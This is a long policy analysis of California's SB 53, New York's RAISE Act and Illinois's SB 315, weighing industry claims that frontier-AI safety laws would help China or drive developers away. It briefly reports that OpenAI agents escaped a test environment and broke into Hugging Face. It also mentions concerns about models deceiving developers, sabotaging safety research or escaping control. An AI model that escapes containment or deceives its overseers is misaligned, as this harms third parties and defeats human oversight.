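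The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but the penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A startup that trained a frontier model and did not publish its transparency report would break the law but not face that penalty.

No step on this list makes a developer wait for the state, which is the important point for the overtaking claim. Officials don't review reports before release, and the quarterly summaries don't hold up training. A developer decides what to promise in its own framework, but those promises could still cause a delay, because if it promises two weeks of testing before each release, it must do that testing.

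### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

OpenAI argued more directly than it had in 2024 that state regulation would help foreign rivals. On August 11, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane (2025) argued that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from rules that burdened their US competitors "with inconsistent standards". He did not name SB 53, and his recommendations concerned California's rules on frontier models in general.

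The passage joins the unbound-rival claim to the patchwork claim. Lehane attributed China's gain to inconsistency between standards, and OpenAI (2025) similarly blamed "patchwork regulations" in its public summary of the letter. This is narrower than the claim that any safety duty helps China. The overtaking claim also depends on safety duties slowing American developers, but Lehane did not say which duty would slow OpenAI or by how much. If the duties don't slow American developers, a Chinese company that ignored SB 53 would save only some paperwork.

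Lehane asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations had encumbered California's aerospace and technology industries. He assumed, without showing it, that the rules under discussion would impede innovation. SB 53 doesn't restrict techniques or block products. A closer parallel would be a 1960s law requiring rocket builders to publish their safety procedures and report fatal accidents. Such a law might have irritated the builders, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the United States from landing on the Moon.

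The letter's relocation claim concerned startups, which Lehane urged the state to protect from "a liability regime that pushes them out of California" and from compliance work that larger companies could better bear. He warned against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", referring to the 1970 statute that many people blame for the state's housing shortage. The relocation claim was out of date as a criticism of SB 53, because the bill created no liability for harms and the Assembly committee had already proposed a revenue threshold to spare startups. It fits SB 1047 better. OpenAI also wrote in its public summary that "Large firms can absorb those costs", which weakens the wider argument about China. SB 53 puts its heavier duties only on large firms, and if they can absorb the costs, the law is unlikely to slow them enough for China to overtake them.

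Lehane mainly asked California to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign. It had also committed to letting the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models for national security risks. OpenAI was therefore asking for a rule under which its existing commitments would satisfy California.

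This request is hard to reconcile with the idea that the duties themselves are ruinous. Lehane wrote that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, by the law firm Steptoe, calls the EU's rules for general-purpose models the closest existing legislation to SB 53. By default, those rules treat a model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. If OpenAI could accept such duties in Europe and still compete with Chinese developers, it could probably do the same in California.

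OpenAI had a fair reply, which is that a company may accept European rules to reach a large market and still object to a second set that adds cost without adding safety. The two sets differ. Under the EU's rules, developers give their safety plans privately to an agency, as Wiener's office noted, whereas California requires them to publish a less detailed version. The complaint about inconsistent standards therefore still holds, but it concerns only the extra work that California adds to Europe's. In May 2026 OpenAI published a single governance framework for both regimes, according to AESOP Academy (2026), a small website. If that is right, the company found a fairly easy way to handle the inconsistency.

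The proposal would also have left California with nothing to enforce if a developer signed the EU code and then broke it, because signing alone would have met the state's requirements. Legislators adopted a narrower version. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, and a developer may follow those instead. If it breaks them, it also violates SB 53. The law has no such option for the EU code.

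### Other companies and the trade groups

GovTech named Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents, and described a late surge of lobbying money. Neither company is on the Assembly committee's list of registered positions, nor are Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Trade associations made most of the formal case against the bill. According to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Andreessen Horowitz suggested in a blog post that some California bills could violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits state interference with interstate trade. That objection is about state power and doesn't depend on competition with China.

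The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, warned that uncertainty over abstract risks, such as a model evading human control, "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad", as quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The association offered no example of a company considering a move. It also criticized a $100 million compute-cost threshold that the final text doesn't contain. The uncertainty it described is real, since nobody can say precisely when a risk becomes "foreseeable and material". But a developer pays penalties for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow its own framework, and it can check for itself whether it has done most of those things.

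CalChamber, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, took a softer position on SB 53, "oppose unless amended", as did the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the trade group TechNet. CalChamber and its allies already held this position on July 16, when the bill still covered more companies and the committee was about to add audits, so the September amendments cannot explain the change. Their later letter welcomed amendments that reduced the detail required in safety frameworks and turned parts of the transparency reports into summaries. The groups did not drop their opposition, although the committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

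The three associations cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small developer can build a powerful and potentially risky model, an example the working group had also used. They argued that SB 53 should therefore regulate according to a model's risk instead of its developer's size, so their letter used Chinese competition as an argument for covering more developers. Their other objections, as the committee quoted them, were practical and suggest that they expected their members to stay and comply. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, more flexibility in the 15-day deadline and stronger protection for trade secrets, and they called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive.

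### Anthropic's support and Newsom's reasons

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) said that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, as OpenAI did, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also said the bill would formalize practices that many developers, including Anthropic, already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples.

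Anthropic also made an argument about competition that runs against OpenAI's. It wrote that without a legal requirement, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with one another. A shared requirement removes that incentive among the companies that obey it. The argument is weaker if a Chinese competitor ignores the law, and Anthropic didn't address that case. As with SB 1047, the company stood to gain from a rule that made competitors do what it was already doing.

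Newsom (2025) gave the Senate his reasons in a short message, *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*. He wrote that California's position as a technology leader let it offer a blueprint for others, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework". He credited the working group's report and asked the legislature to align the law with any federal standards that were at least as protective. He did not mention China.

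In a press release that day, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), Newsom said the state had proven that it could regulate while its AI industry continued to thrive. According to the release, California had 15.7% of US AI job postings in 2024, against 8.8% for Texas. Those figures suggest why Newsom was willing to take the risk, but they predate the law, so they can't show how the industry responded to it.

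### The first year

Anthropic published its compliance plan on December 19, 2025, before any other major developer and less than two weeks before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). By July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index linked this activity to approaching deadlines in both the US and the EU, so it can't be attributed to SB 53 alone. The institute, which had supported the bill, found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

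The first public dispute came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's published framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

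OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. The model had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, though the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect measures. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

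The law did not stop the release, and the dispute was over whether OpenAI had kept a promise it had written itself. Developers might respond by writing vaguer promises or by keeping the ambitious ones in a separate document. TensorFeed, a small technology site, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now each maintain a voluntary safety policy alongside a framework written for the law. If courts accept that division, a company could break its voluntary policy without violating its duty under SB 53 to follow the framework.

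A more serious test followed in the summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho reported that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than catastrophic damage falls outside the first three categories of the law's definition. The July version of the bill might have covered the case, because it also counted loss of control that damaged property.

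Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. The department said its wider monitoring covers compliance with California laws in general, so the subpoena isn't clear evidence of enforcement under SB 53. Neither this investigation nor the February complaint is known to have led to a penalty.

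The evidence on cost points to a modest burden, but much of it comes from the law's supporters. Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", which matches Anthropic's account. On the government's side, the state Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. As for delay, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after the law took effect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes striking advances in mathematics and coding during the year after SB 53 passed. One of its co-authors had helped lead the working group behind the law, and progress might have been faster without the law. Still, if the law had seriously held back American developers, there should have been some sign of it that year.

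The report's main concern is that the state still gets too little information, and it recommends stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. California had already passed a 2026 law, SB 813, that sets up a voluntary system of independent assessment from January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI itself asked the state in 2026 to strengthen SB 53. Around December 1, Bonta and a state senator went much further and introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI, as described in CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The bill's stated purpose is to slow AI development, so its opponents will not have to prove that its paperwork would cause delay.

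## New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The bill, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have banned the release of dangerous models and set fines in the tens of millions of dollars. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and in March 2026 she signed a replacement that mostly follows SB 53. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer has yet had to comply with it.

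The best-known American frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so opponents in Albany had less to say about relocation. They predicted that startups and investors would go elsewhere, but their more distinctive warning was the withdrawal claim, that developers would keep their models out of New York.

### What the legislature passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both chambers approved, based coverage on what a company had spent on training. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. A smaller model also counted if its developer had spent more than $5 million on computing to train it using a larger frontier model or that model's outputs, a method called "knowledge distillation". The act's duties applied to any company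 that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models.

The test did not include revenue. The bill could therefore have covered a company like Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's startup, which has no revenue but probably runs large training jobs, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

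Before releasing or using a frontier model, a developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and put appropriate safeguards in place. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release or use the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting on its own in a seriously criminal way.

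The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and could ask a court for an injunction. As under SB 1047, an injunction could have delayed a release for months. The New York bill was otherwise less demanding than SB 1047, since it required no shutdown capability, no protocol before training began and no outside audit.

Anthropic, which had cautiously favored SB 1047 in its final form, had reservations about this bill. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called key definitions overly broad or unclear. The definition of a "safety incident", which a developer had to report within 72 hours, partly supports his criticism. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the episode gave demonstrable evidence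 of a greater risk of critical harm. Companies now sell models as agents that take many steps without being asked, and it would have been hard to decide which of those steps were evidence of a greater risk.

New York's original, broad definition would also have been useful, because it would probably have covered the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which California found too minor to report under SB 53.

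### Warnings that models would disappear from New York

Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source AI developers and researchers, told legislative leaders that the bill would force frontier developers to limit their research and business in the state. It predicted that providers of free, open models would "prohibit New York companies from using their models", leaving those companies to pay for alternatives or use outdated ones. It also said the bill might lead to a "flight of AI developers". It did not name any developer that planned to bar New York companies or leave.

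The association's argument depended on its claim that the bill would make developers liable for harms they could not prevent. But when a person misused a model, the bill counted the harm against the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable result, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. The bill also gave injured people no new right to sue. The association had a better point about open models, because the ban on risky releases, like SB 1047, might have led a cautious developer to keep a large model closed.

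A coalition of trade associations and think tanks had made a milder version of the withdrawal claim in May, saying that companies "may hesitate to deploy advanced AI tools here". Its letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, criticized an earlier draft of the bill. Two of its main complaints, about yearly independent audits and fines tied to a company's computing budget and headcount, were out of date by the time of the vote. The coalition also complained that New York was trying to regulate developers "irrespective of their physical location", which undercuts any claim that they would relocate to avoid the law.

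Developers could more realistically have avoided the New York bill by withdrawing from the state than they could have avoided SB 1047 by withdrawing from California, because the New York bill applied only to models with some connection to the state. A company that trained its models in California could have avoided it by blocking customers in New York. This would have been harder for developers of open-weight models, because the bill counted a model as deployed once its developer made it "foreseeably available" to others. A developer that posts weights on a public website can foresee that New Yorkers will download them, even if the license forbids it.

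According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Bores replied that no AI company had an economic reason to keep its models from New Yorkers. New York has the third-largest economy of any state, so a company would be giving up a large market to avoid writing a safety protocol. His argument is convincing for the bill's paperwork requirements but less so for its ban on risky releases. A developer that feared an injunction or a $30 million fine over one powerful model might have withheld that model from New York for a while and sold everything else there. The final law contains neither the ban nor a fine that large.

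### Who raised China, and to whom

Neither the two letters to the legislature nor the advertisements that Transformer described mentioned China. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran messages on X saying that overregulation "could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs" and Facebook advertisements calling the bill bad for startups. Its handout, *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY*, predicted that the bill "could drive talent and capital elsewhere" and would eventually cover every startup. As evidence, it cited the $5 million threshold for distilled models, but a startup that had distilled one such model would have had no duties until its total spending on frontier training passed $100 million.

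Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) itself made less local arguments. The Decoder also reported that Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, argued that the bill would only hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. He did not explain how, but the firm did in an essay on the roles of Congress and the states. It argued that developers would spend substantial resources working through differing state rules, that their products would suffer, and that "users will simply get their AI products from other countries", possibly including China and Russia. The essay cited the release of DeepSeek's model as proof that the danger was already real.

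This version combines the patchwork claim with the overtaking claim, and it is more carefully argued than most because it includes an account of where the time and money would go. But it depends on the states' rules diverging, and New York ended up copying California's. The DeepSeek example adds little support because DeepSeek released the model that alarmed American companies in January 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier AI law. The example shows that a Chinese developer can compete, but it isn't evidence about the effect of state regulation.

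Supporters answered with an argument about competition among American companies. Bores told Transformer that developers had broken the spirit of safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and that a legal minimum would offset the "extremely strong incentive to take a shortcut" under pressure from investors. He and Gounardes agreed with the industry that a federal standard would be better, but they didn't expect Congress to pass one.

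### Hochul's rewrite

A governor of New York can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass changes to it, called chapter amendments. The governor therefore "isn't just in a binary choice of signing or vetoing", Bores told Tech Brew (2025). This gave lobbyists a second chance to influence the bill after the June vote. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, urged Hochul to veto it, according to the National Law Review. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. The sponsors put the total at "millions" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), without giving a breakdown.

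In negotiations, Hochul first proposed replacing the bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors won back several stricter terms. She signed the June text in December, and lawmakers promised to approve the agreed changes in the new year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws eight days before she signed.

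The table compares the June text with the amended one, which the New York State Senate has also published.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | In force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban; the developer must publish how it handles such risks |
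| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, under a broad definition | Within 72 hours, under California's narrower definition |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Attorney general may seek them | No provision |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general brings the lawsuits |

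The changes removed nearly everything that could have delayed a release. The law that takes effect in January has neither the ban nor the injunction that an opponent could have cited in June 2025 to support a prediction that the bill would slow American developers.

New York added some duties that California lacks. A large developer must file a disclosure statement every two years, listing its New York offices and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It must also pay a share of the new office's running costs. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, though the specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. A developer whose owners want to stay anonymous might still have a reason to avoid New York.

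The office can also write rules, including further reporting and publication requirements. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists this power among the differences a developer must plan for. California gives its agency no similar power. A company can't yet know what New York will require in 2028, which supports the patchwork claim better than the 72-hour deadline does.

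It is harder to say how much of the rewrite the industry caused. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, concluded that technology companies "aggressively asserted their views" and led Hochul to soften the bill. They reported that she pressed for much lower fines, and that strong efforts to extend the reporting deadline to 15 days failed. Tech:NYC, which had wanted a veto, called the result "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" on the day Hochul signed (Tech:NYC, 2025). The industry got most of what it had asked for short of a veto. SB 53 probably made this easier, because Hochul could offer a finished text that another Democratic governor had already signed.

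Her stated reasons were about drafting. In her approval memo, quoted by Berman and Oberfield, she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She also noted in the memo that developers reporting an incident could describe the limits of what they knew about models modified by unrelated third parties, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). This point addressed part of the open-source objection. In a public statement, she said the law built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", quoted in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025).

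None of these reasons concerns China or companies leaving New York. Hochul may have worried about both in private, and Berman and Oberfield thought business concerns had strongly influenced her. But of the five claims, only the patchwork claim visibly affected the law, and Hochul responded to it by matching California's rules.

Governor Hochul's switch from a cost test to a revenue test made the claim that the law doesn't bind Chinese rivals a little more accurate. City & State pointed out that the original cost test would also have covered AI companies in countries such as China that generally have lower revenue. A Chinese developer with a costly model and modest sales would have had the same duties as OpenAI if it offered that model in New York. Under the revenue test, it has only the lighter duties, even if its model is as capable as OpenAI's.

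### The letter to the Commerce Department

On February 19, 2026, five weeks before Hochul signed the amendments, Republican Representatives Nick Langworthy of New York and Gabe Evans of Colorado asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to include the RAISE Act in a federal review of state AI laws. December's executive order had told Lutnick to carry out the review.

Evans and Langworthy (2026) opened their letter by arguing that the United States must lead in AI or risk ceding economic growth and "global AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party". Evans said more bluntly in his office's press release, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (2026), that the country could lead the world in AI or "regulate it into the hands of Communist China". Neither man said how the RAISE Act would slow an American developer or by how much. They cited an estimate of 40,000 jobs lost by 2030 for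 Colorado's law on automated decisions but gave no figure for New York.

They also wrote, wrongly, that the Act imposed "mandatory annual audits", which appear in neither the June text nor the amended one. Judging by the letter's footnotes, the error seems to come from an earlier version of the bill. The letter links to that version and quotes the coalition letter of May 2025, which had objected to the audits in it. The mistake was easy to make, and Cooley also makes it in its account of the original law. But audits were the costliest duty on the members' list. Without them, the list consists of incident reports and "broad liability provisions", which by then meant civil fines that Hochul and the legislature had already agreed to cut by 90%.

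Evans and Langworthy made a stronger argument about the law's reach. They objected that covering any model deployed even partly in New York made the state a "de facto national regulator" and raised constitutional questions about interstate commerce. This objection is serious, but it is in tension with the warning about China, because a wider reach makes it harder, at least on paper, for foreign developers to serve American customers without being covered by the law.

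### The campaign against Bores

In August 2025, while the bill awaited Hochul's decision, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its main funders were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the group had raised over $100 million and taken sides in nearly 30 races. Its best-known target was Bores, who was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan.

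When the group announced the campaign in November 2025, it combined the patchwork claim with the claim that China would overtake the United States. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted the group as calling the RAISE Act a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". In the same statement, the group said such laws would slow American progress and open the door for China to win the race for AI leadership. Like Midha, it didn't say which duty would cause the delay.

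The argument about China seems to have mattered less once the campaign was aimed at voters. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) described the contest a week before the vote without mentioning an advertisement about China. It reported that Leading the Future supported regulation as long as Congress took the lead, and that the group accused Anthropic and its investors of buying the seat for Bores. The group had also come to accept the amended RAISE Act, though it still called Bores's views extreme. If it believed that the law would let China win the AI race, accepting the amended version makes sense only if the amendments removed that danger, in which case its warning no longer applies to the law New York has.

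Bores soon had wealthy supporters of his own. Public First, a rival network, backed him, partly with money from Anthropic, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million. Fortune (2026) reported that groups favoring AI safety rules spent $19 million for Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal election records to put the two main networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million. Fortune's larger total may include money from other groups. By Sledge's count, the race accounted for about two-fifths of the two networks' spending on primaries that year.

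On the night of June 23, CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) projected that Bores had lost to Lasher, a fellow member of the Assembly. Lasher took 39% of the vote. The result is a poor test of what voters think about AI regulation or China, because Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act and promised after his victory to pursue the same agenda on AI. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said "we win either way" before the vote.

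The result also doesn't show that Bores lost because of Leading the Future's spending, since his supporters spent more than twice as much. Michigan Public reported that the many advertisements, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have made him better known in a crowded field.

Bores had warned that the spending would scare other legislators away from regulating AI. In his concession speech, quoted by WYSU (2026), he said his opponents had instead learned "just how ready people are to push back". The industry groups became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which campaign finance experts attributed to public anger about data centers and jobs.

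## Illinois's SB 315 and the split among developers in 2026

With OpenAI's support, Illinois enacted the first state law requiring large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year. Two years earlier, OpenAI had warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. By 2026 the organized opposition came mainly from trade associations, and three of them wrote to Illinois officials without mentioning China.

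Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. The bill dated from January 2025, under the title "BUSINESS-TECH", but Senator Mary Edly-Allen added the safety provisions only in May 2026, through a series of amendments. Republicans supported the bill from early on. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026) shows a 13 to 0 committee vote for the second amendment, and several Republicans later became co-sponsors.

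### What the audit adds

Most of the law follows California's and New York's. From January 1, 2027, frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the state. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Schweikert reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that legislators postponed these duties from 2027 in amendments that drew on requests from Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The extra year matters mainly for the audit, because California already requires the same companies to publish a framework.

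The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor checks whether the developer has published its framework and reports, followed the framework and avoided misleading statements about it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, but does not have to decide whether a model is safe. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

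The act does not require a developer to wait for the auditor before training or releasing a model. A bad report could embarrass a company or help the attorney general sue it, but a yearly audit should mostly require money and staff time. The audit therefore raises the cost of compliance more than it causes the delay on which the overtaking claim depends.

An outside auditor creates another way for secrets to leak. The developer must show the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, and a foreign intelligence service might find an audit firm easier to break into than an AI company. The act lets developers reduce this risk by insisting on reviews at their own offices and forbidding auditors to take notes or copies.

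Two other provisions affect the patchwork claim. As Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the act prevents local governments from regulating AI, so Chicago can't add its own frontier rules. It also lets a developer comply by following a designated federal rule, but only if that rule requires independent audits substantially equivalent to Illinois's. A federal law that copied SB 53 would not qualify, so developers would still need the Illinois audit unless that law overrode state law.

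### What the opponents wrote

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) names NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress as trade groups that opposed the audit as premature. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* also names TechNet in its account of the opposition. The split was less among developers than between two leading developers and much of the industry's lobby. The Chamber of Progress lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, but their partnership doesn't establish what each company thought of SB 315. NetChoice stated in its letters that its views were not necessarily those of its members.

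NetChoice made the relocation claim most directly. Its letter to the governor, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST* (Bos, 2026), predicted that frontier development would "move to more hospitable jurisdictions" if Illinois imposed uncertain and expensive duties while other states had clearer rules or none. Bos described this as a lost opportunity to compete for jobs and named no developer that planned to leave. She also argued that companies in Illinois would bear costs that competitors elsewhere would not. But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the law also applies to developers based in other states. A large competitor in Texas that offers its models to Illinois customers would therefore need an audit too.

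Bos's earlier testimony to a House committee, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act OPPOSITION TESTIMONY* (2026), was partly out of date when she gave it. She objected to a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a definition of risks to children. Neither is among the duties in the enacted law, and the House made no amendments after her testimony. She left both objections out of the veto request a week later.

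The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) wrote to Edly-Allen about competition between states, warning that the package of AI bills could undermine Illinois's "edge as a hub for innovative companies" and would probably lower the state's place in CTA's innovation ranking. The second prediction is about CTA's own scoring, so it isn't independent evidence of economic harm. CTA was more persuasive in asking Illinois to wait and see how the California and New York laws worked, since New York's had not yet taken effect.

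CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) objected that Illinois was requiring audits before anyone had established professional standards, licenses or a reliable supply of auditors. It recommended following Virginia, which had ordered a study of whether independent verification was feasible. It did not predict that developers would leave or that China would gain. Its objection to the audits is a serious practical one, because the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and no such standards existed for frontier AI safety. An accountant can check whether a company published a report on time, but judging whether the company carried out the safety tests it described takes more expertise. The 2028 start date leaves some time to solve the problem, but the act doesn't put anyone in charge of writing the standards.

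Supporters had weak arguments too. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, cited a mass shooting inspired by AI and the use of AI to attack a water utility, according to PYMNTS. Neither example fits easily within the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers expert help with weapons of mass destruction, models that commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. In each case, the potential damage must be very large.

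The White House opposed state AI laws, though it is not known to have commented on SB 315 specifically. Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* described the legislature as defying the Trump administration's warning to hold back while a national framework emerged. In mid-June, Fortune (2026) found no sign that the administration had carried out its threats to sue states over AI laws or withhold money from them. The Daily Herald quoted Pritzker as responding that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to.

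### How OpenAI's position changed

Moore (2026) reported in Capitol News Illinois on May 14 that two of the industry's largest companies already backed the proposal. Anthropic told WIRED that it was the first AI developer to support the bill, and that the law would set "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". That fits its support for SB 53. OpenAI's endorsement was more surprising, because in August 2025 it had asked California to accept its existing commitments in place of new state duties.

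OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on June 3, proposed building a federal framework on the consensus the company saw in the state laws. Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, followed with *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, nine days after Pritzker signed SB 315. He wrote that until Congress acts, states should pass laws that "mirror one another" and so create a national standard in practice. He called this "reverse federalism" and said the laws should all include published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits.

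By September OpenAI was asking for more than the existing laws required. It had urged California to strengthen SB 53, including by requiring developers to notify another organization promptly in writing if a model breaks through that organization's security during development or testing and reaches protected systems or data. Lehane (2026) repeated this proposal in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He also wrote that developers should have to monitor models for behavior that violates human intent, and that they should slow or stop development when they can't meet safety standards.

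In the same essay, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. SB 813 covered independent assessment, and AB 1405 set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Both could help supply what CCIA said Illinois lacked. The other two concerned young people's use of companion chatbots and screening orders for synthetic genes. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could influence only the governor's decision.

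Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but he didn't say when that support began. While SB 53 was pending, GovTech named OpenAI among the bill's most vocal opponents. OpenAI's president also helped fund the group that campaigned against Alex Bores over the RAISE Act.

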